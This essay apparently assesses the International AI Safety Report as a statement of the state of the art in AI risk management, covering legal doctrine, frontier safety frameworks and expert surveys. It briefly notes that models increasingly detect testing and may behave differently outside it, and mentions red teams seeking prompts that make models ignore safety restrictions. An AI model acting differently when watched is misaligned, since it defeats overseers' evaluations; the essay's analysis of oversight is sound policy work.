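# The International AI Safety Report as a statement of the state of the art in AI risk management

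## What is the International AI Safety Report?

The International AI Safety Report surveys research on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and what techniques exist for managing those risks. It is written for policymakers but does not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the report, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. An interim version was followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short supplements between them.

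### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, the summit's chair announced that 29 countries and the European Union had agreed to support an independent report on "frontier AI", the most capable models of the day (UK government, *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks*, 2023). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, credited the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate research for governments (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

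The chair's statement set limits that still hold. The writers were to summarise existing research rather than produce their own, to identify priorities for further research, and to make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The statement also gave the report a narrower subject than it has today, covering the capabilities and risks of frontier AI but not techniques for reducing those risks. By January 2025 these techniques, which anyone looking for a technical standard would turn to first, had become one of the report's three main questions.

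The name took some time to settle, which is worth knowing for anyone who goes looking for the older documents. The "State of the Science" report became the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety when the UK government announced its advisory panel. The interim version carried a slightly different title again, and the present name arrived with the first full edition. The series so far runs as follows:

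- The interim report came out in May 2024, for the AI summit in Seoul. At that point the UK government expected the final version by the end of the year.
- The 2025 edition followed on 29 January 2025, and the AI Action Summit in Paris received it in February, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).
- The first Key Update, a short supplement on new capabilities and what they imply for risk, appeared in October 2025.
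- The second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, bears the date 25 November 2025 in the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).
- The 2026 edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time to inform the AI Impact Summit in India later that month, as the International AI Safety Report's own press release (2026) explained.

The Key Updates were not part of the plan made at Bletchley. The writers added them because the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", as they put it in an article written when the first update appeared and quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio explained the subject of the second update by saying that news about capabilities needed to come with clear paths to managing the risks, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

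No further edition or Key Update seems to have followed by early October 2026. In September, the Kenyan newspaper The Standard still covered the 2026 edition as the current one in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, an article about the edition's release at a Kenyan university.

### What the report is about

Both full editions are about general-purpose AI, which the 2026 edition defines as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one thing, such as play chess or rank search results. The language models behind chatbots, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are general-purpose AI. So are image and video generators, and so are AI agents, which carry out tasks in the world with little human supervision. The definition also covers models that predict the structure of biological molecules,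 because researchers can adapt them to many purposes.

Here, a *model* is the trained program. A *system* is one or more models together with whatever surrounds them, such as a chat window or a filter that checks what users type. The difference matters for safety because a developer can put a protective measure in the model or in the parts around it.

Developers train a model on very large amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small, connected processing units. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. After training, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run and modify the model.

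This way of building software makes a model's behavior hard to predict, which complicates all of AI risk management. An engineer can use a bridge's design to calculate the load it will bear, but researchers still understand the inner workings of AI models too poorly for anyone to work out what a model will do from its weights. Developers have to rely largely on testing, and much of what Bengio and colleagues survey is either a way to test models or a way to limit the damage when the tests miss something.

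### The three questions, and the chapter that matters most here

The 2026 edition has three chapters, each answering one question. The first chapter covers what general-purpose AI can do today and how its capabilities might change. It explains the technology and then presents four scenarios for the period to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress.

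Chapter 2 sorts the risks into malicious use (crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable behaviour and loss of human control over systems) and systemic risks (labour market disruption and the weakening of people's ability to make their own choices).

The third question is "What risk management approaches exist, and how effective are they?" As the UK government gave it, the corresponding question in the 2025 edition was only what mitigation techniques there are. The content may not have changed much, since the 2025 edition also set out to evaluate techniques. But a standard depends on the second half of the new question, because deciding which techniques a careful developer ought to use requires a judgement of how well each one works, as well as a list of what other people have tried.

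Chapter 3, which takes up this question, fills about fifty of the edition's 220 pages, in five sections.

The opening section covers the technical and institutional challenges that make general-purpose AI hard to manage. New capabilities sometimes appear without warning. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Developers have commercial reasons to withhold information, and competition pushes them to put speed ahead of caution.

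The longest section, at fifteen pages, covers risk management practices, which are organisational methods for identifying, analysing, reducing and governing risk. Three of these practices come up often in discussions of AI safety.

Model evaluations test how a model performs on a particular task. Some measure useful skills, while others test for dangerous ones, such as enough knowledge to help someone carry out a cyberattack. Companies and governments rely partly on these results when making decisions about releasing a model.

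In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers to find a model's weaknesses. A red team might look for a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety restrictions. It can adapt its approach to each model, unlike a standardised test, which gives every model the same tasks.

Frontier AI Safety Frameworks are documents in which companies set out how they plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. Many of their commitments are conditional. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the company will apply certain measures, such as restricting who has access to it. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they put the thresholds, and what happens when a model reaches one.

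The International AI Safety Report has a twelve-page section on technical safeguards, which are protective measures that developers build into a model or place around it. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, or train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. Once the model is trained, they can add filters that block harmful requests and answers, and monitor the reasoning steps that some models write out before answering. Each of these safeguards sometimes fails, so Bengio and colleagues emphasise "defence-in-depth", which means layering several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses.

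The last two sections are shorter and cover open-weight models and societal resilience. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Researchers and smaller companies gain a lot from this, but a developer cannot recall the weights after publication, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. The section on societal resilience assumes that some harmful incidents will happen whatever developers do. It covers measures such as hardening critical infrastructure, building tools that detect AI-generated content, and preparing institutions to respond to new threats. Much of this is work for governments and public bodies, so the section is less relevant to a rule addressed to AI developers than the sections on practices and safeguards.

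### What the 2026 edition left out

After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second full edition (2026) to what they call "emerging risks", the risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first full edition (2025) covered.

Bengio gives two reasons in his foreword. Uncertainty is high at the frontier, so a rigorous review is especially valuable there. The narrower scope also keeps the report from duplicating other work, in particular that of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a wider remit. (Bengio co-chairs that panel too, with Maria Ressa. It released a preliminary report in July 2026, and Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, lists uneven access to computing power and the poor coverage of most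 of the world's languages among its subjects.)

This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the report less useful as a reference. A developer who needs to know the best current way to reduce bias in a model or protect personal data has to go back to the 2025 edition, whose evidence is a year older, or look elsewhere. At most, the 2026 edition describes the state of the art for frontier risks.

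The International AI Safety Report and the EU's AI Act define "systemic risks" differently. In the report, they are risks that come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, such as job losses. The Act uses the term for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is a plausible example of systemic risk in the Act's sense, but the 2026 edition of the report covers biological weapons under malicious use. The report notes the difference in a footnote and in the glossary. A reader who knows the term from European law and reads only the report's pages on systemic risks will miss most of what they need.

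### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say the report is meant to help policymakers with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that prove useless or harmful. If it waits for conclusive evidence, society may be unprotected when harm occurs.

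The dilemma also explains why the report focuses on frontier AI, where scientific understanding is weakest and the problem is most acute. For some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, researchers have solid data on real cases. For others, especially those that depend on capabilities AI may acquire later, they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. The 2026 edition aims to assess the strength of research published before December 2025, and each section identifies gaps in the evidence as well as findings.

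A report of this kind can show a government what researchers knew at a given date and how sure they were. It cannot remove the dilemma, because the government still has to decide whether that is enough to act on.

Lawmakers can ease the problem by requiring developers to meet the "state of the art", instead of prescribing a particular test or filter that may be obsolete in two years. The state of the art is roughly the most advanced measures that are proven enough to demand. The requirement then changes as the science does, without anyone having to amend the text. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 takes this approach in its chapter on safety and security.

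But a requirement of this sort only works if developers can find out what the state of the art is and regulators can tell whether developers have met it. The Code does not specify where to find this information. The International AI Safety Report is one candidate because it has a chapter on what techniques exist and how well they work, experts from many countries support it, and it has been updated several times. However, its purpose is to inform governments, not to measure any company's conduct.

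## What must a document do to state the state of the art?

The phrase "state of the art" is much older than AI regulation, and courts and regulators in other fields have had to work out what it requires of people who build dangerous things. Their answers differ on who decides whether a measure counts and on whether someone must already have used it successfully. What a document must contain depends on which answers apply.

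### Three formulas from a nuclear case

The best-known treatment comes from a dispute over a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, in western Germany. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a reactor only if its operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. In December 1972 they granted a first partial permit for a prototype fast breeder reactor, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. An appeal court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for a technology that produces and recycles plutonium, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), that court upheld the Act and distinguished three formulas that a legislature can use to make a legal duty keep up with technology.

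If a statute refers to the *generally recognised rules of technology*, an agency or court only has to find out what most practising technicians think, which is fairly easy. But the law lags behind new techniques, because most technicians must accept a technique before anyone can demand it.

A reference to the *state of the art* removes the lag, because a measure no longer needs general recognition or confirmation in practice. In the German text, the judges wrote that this moves the legal yardstick to the "front" of technical development. But it also makes the facts harder for agencies and courts to establish, because they can't simply ask what most technicians do. They have to understand the technical disagreement and take a side.

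The Atomic Energy Act used the most demanding formula, the *state of science and technology*. According to the full German judgment, an operator must take whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary, and if engineers cannot yet build them, the authority must refuse the licence. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, an overview by Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes the formula too weakly, as what is technically feasible at present.

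Each formula calls for a different kind of document. A survey of what engineers do would establish the generally recognised rules. A good review of recent research would cover much of the state of science and technology, whether or not anyone had turned the findings into equipment. The state of the art lies between these two and is harder to document. A survey of practice isn't enough, because the best measure may not be common yet, and a review of research isn't enough, because the measure has to be something an operator can use. Whoever writes the document has to judge which newer techniques are ready.

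The judges recognised that such terms are vague, and wrote that a legislature that uses them leaves agencies and courts to make up a "regulatory deficit". But they thought rigid rules would hold back both technical development and the protection of people's rights, so they preferred to tolerate some legal uncertainty. They also accepted that a licence could be lawful even though nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty, but the more serious the possible harm, the less likely an accident had to be.

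Later German rules moved the state of the art a little closer to practice. According to KAN, the ordinances on hazardous substances and on industrial safety define it by the development of advanced processes, equipment and operating methods, and direct employers in particular to comparable methods that have proved themselves in the field. A new measure can therefore qualify, but is more likely to if something similar has worked elsewhere.

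### Relevant good practice in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 uses a different phrase, requiring employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already explained those words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer must therefore still take a precaution whose burden seems somewhat greater than its benefit.

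Employers rarely have to do this weighing from scratch. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, usually starts by asking whether they follow *relevant good practice*, meaning risk-control standards that it has judged to satisfy the law in that kind of case. These standards may come from its own approved codes, a standards body or an industry association. Small firms then don't have to study the engineering literature, and inspectors have something definite to compare a workplace with. This helps less with a new technology, for which there may be no good practice yet.

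In Germany, a court can decide whether a measure belongs to the state of the art by judging how advanced and usable it is, without an official list, whereas in Britain a standard becomes good practice because the regulator recognises it.

### The AI Act and the Code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. Here, "state of the art" describes the protocols and tools for evaluating a model, not the safeguards a provider adds afterwards.

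The words "standardised" and "state of the art" are also in tension. A protocol becomes standard once enough people have agreed on it, and by then researchers may have found something better. The think tank interface pointed out in *The GPAI Code of Practice* that European standards bodies can take years to write a technical standard. That was too slow for duties about to become enforceable, which is partly why the EU has a Code of Practice.

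*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies the definitions that the Act lacks. (Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups.) The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the processes, measures and techniques that providers of general-purpose AI models accept as best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time.

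Unlike the state of the art, best practice requires acceptance by a small group of companies. A majority of German technicians may mean thousands of people in hundreds of firms, whereas only twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. These companies compete with one another, but they share an interest in keeping their obligations manageable. If none of them accepts a measure, it cannot be best practice, however well it works. The state of the art is defined as lying somewhere beyond what providers accept, but the Code leaves open how far beyond and who is to judge.

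Samwald and colleagues also define "appropriate" measures in a way that leaves room for methods more innovative than the state of the art. Under the recitals, which set out the principles behind the Code, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, but a provider may use something less advanced if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk that way. If a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, regulators and other providers should treat this as an advance in the state of the art. The state of the art is therefore the Code's default, and a provider may depart from it if it can prove that its alternative is adequate. A reference document would have to name each measure and describe what it achieves, or nobody could tell whether an alternative was equally good.

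### Who decides where the forefront lies

Neither the Act nor the Code explains how to determine which measures qualify, or what to do when people make competing claims. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in their policy memo, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. One of its 17 authors, Marta Ziosi, was vice-chair of a working group on the Code, so the memo's interpretation is partly an insider's, though it has no official standing.

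If best practice is what providers accept, and the state of the art goes "beyond" best practice, then providers' acceptance cannot establish the state of the art. Eder and colleagues assign the role of validating measures to scientific debate in the wider community of experts, which includes scholars, civil society and independent specialists. Anyone, including a company, can advance the forefront if the claim is sound. In a summary under the same title, The Future Society (2026), a think tank that co-wrote the memo, lists peer review, independent reproduction and the structured collection of expert opinion as ways to show that a claim is sound.

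The Code's wording allows this reading but does not require it. The forefront could also mean the most advanced measure that any single provider uses, even if the others have not accepted it. A regulator would then study the leading company and pay less attention to the literature. But outsiders often cannot tell which company leads. A developer can announce an excellent safeguard without giving anyone the means to test it, and if regulators accepted such claims without testing, the company making the boldest claims would set the forefront. For this reason, the case for relying on outside experts seems strong.

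Eder and colleagues then propose three criteria for judging a measure, which they base on precedent in EU law:

- *Availability* means that providers can feasibly adopt the measure. The Future Society adds that its inventors need not always publish every detail, since some methods raise security concerns or work less well once everyone knows about them.
- *Proportionality* compares how effective a measure is with how much of a burden it imposes. Ideally, no alternative would give more protection for the same effort. Where a risk is uncertain or unusually high, the precautionary principle justifies asking for more, even at greater cost.
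- *Verifiability* means that people other than the provider can check the claims. They need clear documentation of the methods and, where a claim rests on experiments, results they can reproduce.

The European Commission's guide to its machinery rules includes criteria similar to availability and proportionality. According to KAN, the guide says a technical solution matches the state of the art if it is generally available on the market and uses the most effective technical means at a cost that is reasonable given the total cost of that kind of machine and the seriousness of the harm. The guide's test doesn't include verifiability, perhaps because machinery needs it less. An inspector can examine a metal guard, but an AI developer's filters and training methods are usually on its own servers, where outsiders can't examine them.

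### Measures that nobody has run at scale

The strongest objection to letting researchers define the forefront is that they may set it beyond what any company has done. A safeguard can do well in a laboratory, on a small model and a few thousand test prompts. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs to know more, such as how much computing power the safeguard takes, how many harmless requests it blocks, and whether it holds up against attackers who have months to probe it. If the state of the art includes whatever researchers have most recently shown, a provider could fall short of it for failing to run something that nobody has run in a real product. The guide on machinery avoids this by stating that manufacturers do not have to adopt solutions that are still in development.

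Under Eder and colleagues' availability criterion, a measure must be technically feasible, so an aspiration does not count. This excludes some measures that researchers might like to see. For example, Samwald and colleagues include techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour among their examples of safety mitigations. A provider could hardly be at fault for lacking such a guarantee if nobody knows how to produce one for a model the size of its own.

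But the answer deals with only part of the objection. "Technically feasible" is a weaker condition than "generally available on the market", and a measure can be feasible without anyone having tried it at scale. Proportionality helps a little, because it is hard to show that a measure is worth its burden when nobody knows what the burden is. But the precautionary principle has the opposite effect where the stakes are highest, and a regulator might then require a measure whose burden is still unclear.

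A stricter condition that limited the state of the art to measures already in use at full scale would also cause problems. Only the largest developers can run a safeguard at that scale, so they could keep a measure out by declining to try it. This would leave the decision to the providers, as the Code's definition of best practice already does.

The German ordinances point to a sensible middle course, which is to look for comparable methods that have worked in practice. If a filter that blocks help with biological weapons has worked well in a widely used chatbot, a similar filter for chemical weapons could reasonably count as ready, even if it has only passed laboratory tests. A wholly new kind of safeguard would need a serious trial first. To apply such a rule, a regulator would need a list that shows how far each measure has come, from a first experiment to everyday use in products.

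### Five tests for a reference

The three criteria apply to measures. For a document that describes measures, they become questions about what a reader can learn from it. The history of the term suggests two more. The Kalkar judges saw lag as the main weakness of relying on majority opinion, so it matters how current the document is. And British good practice shows how much a regulator's recognition adds, because it turns advice into something an inspector can hold an employer to. That makes five tests:

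1. Can a reader tell which measures are available to providers now, and which are still research?
2. Can a reader see what each measure achieves for its burden, whether the burden is money, computing power or a less useful model?
3. Can someone independent check the claims, starting from the evidence the document gives or cites?
4. Is the document current, and does anyone revise it when the forefront moves?
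5. Does a competent body, such as a regulator, recognise it as a description of what the law requires?

Europe's harmonised standards for machinery are a well-established reference of this kind. European standards organisations write them to support EU product law. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" gives the standards about as much recognition as a technical document can have, but it also depends on their content. KAN cites Commission guidance that a harmonised standard should reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, and that the Commission would otherwise have to withdraw the presumption.

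Standards also do well on availability. Under international and European guidelines, committees should revise a standard once a new technology is stable enough and established on the market, so a manufacturer can be fairly confident of being able to adopt a solution it finds there.

The committees must also write clear and unambiguous specifications, which makes compliance easy to check. If a standard fixes the distance between a guard and a moving blade, an inspector can check it with a tape measure. It is harder to check whether the distance is right, because a standard typically doesn't include all the studies behind its requirements. Burden is similarly hard to check. Committees have to take market conditions into account, but they publish only the outcome of their weighing, so a reader has to trust that they did it well. KAN evidently sees a risk here, because it warns committee members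 against settling for the lowest common denominator when they disagree.

A standard's weak point is that it can go out of date. It can match the state of the art when it comes out, but the technology then moves on while the text stays the same. German courts have recognised this in cases about DIN standards, which are Germany's national standards. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1988 that DIN standards are particularly suitable for determining what safety requires, and in 1998 that a DIN standard may reflect accepted good practice or lag behind it.

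This lag arises partly because committees need time to reach agreement, which is a large part of why authorities and courts trust the result. A machinery standard also includes a new technique only after the market has adopted it, so its content stays close to the generally recognised rules of the Kalkar judgment. The Code requires something more advanced. If the state of the art goes beyond best practice, even an excellent standard of this type would fall slightly short of it, and a document that did describe the forefront would probably lack the kind of agreement that makes a standard authoritative.

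The five tests are also not equally important. A document that no regulator has recognised can still serve as evidence without being binding, and an out-of-date document is still useful for the measures that have not changed. But if readers cannot learn from a document whether the measures work, they cannot use it to choose among them, even if it is officially recognised.

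## Which risk management practices does the report describe, and does it say which are good enough?

The 2026 edition's section on risk management practices covers 37 methods, from threat modelling to whistleblower protection. Bengio and colleagues call their discussion "descriptive". They present current approaches from around the world, with evidence of how well they work where it exists. The section describes what careful developers do but does not say how much of it is enough.

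### Four components and 37 methods

The leading standards for risk management use different vocabularies but typically share four components: identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. Bengio and colleagues draw the first three as a cycle with governance in the middle, since the others work poorly if nobody has to act on the results. They give each component its own table of methods:

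| Component | Purpose | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding and describing risks | Bug bounty programmes, expert consultation, fishbone diagrams, forecasting, risk taxonomies, scenario planning, threat modelling |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Determining the level of a risk and whether it is acceptable | Audits, benchmarks, bowtie method, Delphi method, field-testing, impact assessments, model evaluations, probabilistic risk assessment, red-teaming, risk matrices, risk thresholds, risk tolerance, safety cases, system safety analysis |
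| Risk mitigation | Choosing and applying controls | Acceptable use policies, access control, model specifications, continuous monitoring, defence-in-depth, ecosystem monitoring, if-then commitments, red lines, release strategies |
| Risk governance | Connecting these decisions to how the organisation runs | Documentation, incident reporting, risk management frameworks, risk registers, allocation of responsibility, transparency reports, whistleblower protection |

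The tables list the methods alphabetically, with a few sentences explaining each. Some entries suggest whether a method is already in use or only proposed. Several developers already run bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Fishbone diagrams, which trace an incident back to its possible causes, are well established in other fields, but the entry describes them only as something researchers have proposed for AI. The tables don't include costs, so readers can't use them to weigh a method's benefit against its burden.

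The entries also differ in kind. A company can set up and run a bug bounty programme, whereas risk tolerance is a decision about how much risk to accept, and a risk management framework is a plan for coordinating other methods. The number of the 37 that a company has adopted is therefore a poor measure of its safety, and even thirty may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues add that the lists are not exhaustive and that not every method will suit every developer. A company that leaves one out has not necessarily fallen short.

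For a few methods, the surrounding text goes further than the tables. Benchmarks, or standardised tests, stop distinguishing between models once many of them score near the top. Models increasingly detect that they are being tested and may behave differently outside the test. Red-teaming results depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of rounds of attack, and the tools the model can use. A red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low. These warnings would help a regulator recognise a weak claim, but they don't specify how many rounds of attack a developer should run.

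### How four of the practices work

Four of the practices come up often in debates about what developers should do, but the report has room for only a few sentences on most of them.

**Threat modelling** means working out in advance how harm could come about. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the term has two meanings. In cybersecurity, where it originated, it means looking for threats *to* a system, such as a thief who wants to copy it. In AI safety, it sometimes means looking for threats *from* the system to other people. The 2026 edition of the report contains both definitions, one in the table and one in the text after it. A company could therefore truthfully report that it does threat modelling when it has studied only how thieves might steal its model, and not how criminals might use it.

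The second kind breaks a harmful event into steps. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a criminal group that attacks small businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The group has to collect email addresses, write the malware and compose convincing messages, and AI could make each step faster or easier. In one method they review, analysts estimate how each step would go without AI, use benchmark results to judge how much a model changes it, and then combine the results into an estimate of the overall risk.

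A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. A developer might claim that its chatbot will not give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. It would then divide this into smaller claims, for instance that the model lacks certain knowledge and that filters catch the remaining dangerous answers, and support each with test results. This lets critics see exactly which step to dispute.

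Safety cases are common in other industries, and some AI developers have begun to use them for particular risks. But engineers developed them for mature technical systems, and Ziosi and colleagues argue that they are less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. A safety case can only cover the hazards its writer has thought of, so a polished one may create false confidence about the others. The 2026 edition's entry does not mention this objection.

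An **if-then commitment** is a conditional promise of the kind found in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. A developer might promise to tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if evaluations show that a model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological weapons. The developer makes the promise before it knows the result, when it has less reason to argue that the result doesn't matter. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that a new model had reached such a threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is some evidence that the commitments can change what companies do even when the tests are inconclusive.

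**Defence-in-depth** depends on its layers failing independently. Three filters that each miss one harmful request in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their failures are unrelated, but still one in ten if they all miss the same requests. Bengio and colleagues specify independent layers, but their discussion of the practice doesn't explain how a developer could check for independence. They do suggest safeguards outside the model, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack. Tricks that get past a chatbot's filters are unlikely to get past these controls too.

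### Twelve frameworks compared

Frontier AI Safety Frameworks bring many of these practices together in one document. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish such frameworks. Bengio and colleagues compare those of twelve signatories, as they stood before later revisions. For each company, they list the risks covered, the tiers it sorts them into, and the safeguards for each tier.

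Most of the twelve cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. A minority add other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale (NVIDIA) or child sexual exploitation (Cohere). The differences are larger in what companies plan to do when a model reaches the most serious tier:

| Developer | Most serious tier | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
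| Meta | Critical | Stop development |
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt further development until safeguards and security controls meet a set standard |
| Naver | High risk | Do not deploy |
| Microsoft | High or critical | Further review and mitigations |
| NVIDIA | Model risk 5 | Detailed assessment, with approval from an independent committee such as the company's own AI ethics committee |
| G42 | Level 4 | Maximum safety and security measures |

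A "critical" rating leads to a halt at Meta and to a review at Microsoft. The two companies may define "critical" differently, so the table doesn't establish which is more cautious. Still, it shows that developers have no common practice where a mistake would do the most harm.

Bengio and colleagues regard these frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations now use, but they are uncertain how effective the frameworks are. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies follow them, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audits exist. The frameworks do not fully align with international risk management standards. An earlier study found that companies fulfilled voluntary commitments unevenly, which gives some reason to expect the same here.

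This is the section's plainest verdict, and it applies to the frameworks as a group. The report does not rate any of the twelve above the others. A regulator could cite it to argue that having a framework does not prove that a company manages risk well, but not to argue that a particular company's framework is inadequate.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

The frameworks also typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues give an example from each industry. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

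Two of the twelve AI developers, xAI and Magic, do use numbers, but these are benchmark scores. They measure what a model can do, while the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what else they need and which other defences stand in their way. Capability thresholds are therefore a proxy for risk, and Ziosi and colleagues argue that they make safeguards harder to justify because they are no longer tied to a specific accident or attack. Numerical risk estimates would not necessarily be better, since researchers have no history of AI catastrophes to estimate a rate from, and a precise figure can hide how little anyone knows.

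Even if risk could be measured perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much to accept. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own limits, and Bengio and colleagues write that no established mechanism exists for validating their decisions to accept a risk before release. A regulator could therefore use the 2026 edition to ask whether a company has set a limit, but would need another source to show that the limit allows too much risk.

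Some companies describe their limits in terms of *marginal risk*, meaning how much a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. This is reasonable up to a point, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But companies choose different baselines, and some compare themselves with competitors. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can stay within its company's limit while the total risk keeps rising.

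The ban on recommendations only partly explains why Bengio and colleagues leave the methods unranked. They could say that a method works without telling governments to require it, and they do call some measures effective in their section on technical safeguards. The evidence on organisational practices is thinner. They explain that without more incident reporting and monitoring, it is difficult to tell how much current practices reduce risk or how consistently developers apply them.

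### A ranking from 2024

Expert opinion can partly fill such a gap. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, compiled 27 measures from the literature, many of which are also among the 37 methods. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons risks, and discrimination to take a survey, and 76 completed it. The experts rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce risk in four areas that the AI Act mentions: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

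The experts rated three measures particularly highly. Depending on the area of risk, 70 to 91 per cent agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, 70 to 86 per cent said the same of risk assessments before deployment, and 62 to 87 per cent of third-party audits before deployment. Almost two-thirds of the experts included such audits in the ten measures they chose. Agreement on filtering a model's inputs and outputs varied more, from 51 to 84 per cent, so a single ranking for all risks would have hidden much of the variation between them.

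This goes further than an alphabetical list, but Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume ideal conditions, in which the law required every measure, companies carried it out well and a capable regulator enforced it. Although this assumption makes sense for comparing ideas, it excludes most of what determines whether an audit or a reporting scheme works in practice. The survey also did not fully consider costs, and people from industry, who would know most about them, made up only 8 per cent of the respondents.

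The feasibility figures need similar care. Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91 per cent of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, but they counted only how many ticked "not feasible", and an expert who left the box empty may have had no view. Only 24 experts commented on feasibility, and several doubted, for instance, that anyone could assess a model's risks before training it. The survey also dates from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so it is best read as a record of what specialists thought promising in 2024.

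### Where agreement is missing

Ziosi and colleagues approached the subject from the other side and asked what remains unsolved. Their 29 authors include several contributors to the 2026 edition, among them Malcolm Murray, one of its chapter leads, so the two works differ more in purpose than in their reading of the evidence. They went through the stages of risk management, compared AI practice with established standards, and listed 39 open problems. They sorted these by what stands in the way:

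- Eight problems persist because researchers lack scientific or technical consensus. Five of these concern risk analysis, including how to keep evaluations valid as models improve and how to infer real-world effects from them.
- Nineteen arise because AI practice departs from established risk management or puts it under strain. The questions of when safety cases are appropriate and how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms belong here.
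- Twelve are failures of implementation, where experts broadly agree on the approach but organisations do not apply it well. Examples are taking foreseeable misuse into account and writing documentation that actually reduces risk.

This classification matters for a legal duty to meet the state of the art. Regulators have the strongest case on failures of implementation, because a developer can hardly plead scientific uncertainty about something that experts already agree on. Where researchers disagree about whether a method works at all, a regulator would have to take a side, as the Kalkar judges expected under this formula. The counts of open problems are less informative, because Ziosi and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they warn that an area may have few open problems because researchers understand it too poorly to describe the difficulties.

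Their findings also complicate the 2024 ranking. The measures experts rated highly are underspecified, so two companies could both claim to use them while doing very different things. A third-party audit can mean sending questions to a model from outside or examining its weights and training data. Ziosi and colleagues consider the first kind insufficient for a rigorous safety assessment, while the second may expose a developer's secrets, and experts have not agreed how much access auditors should have. Incident reporting is underspecified too, because nobody has settled what counts as a reportable incident, especially when harm builds up slowly over many conversations.

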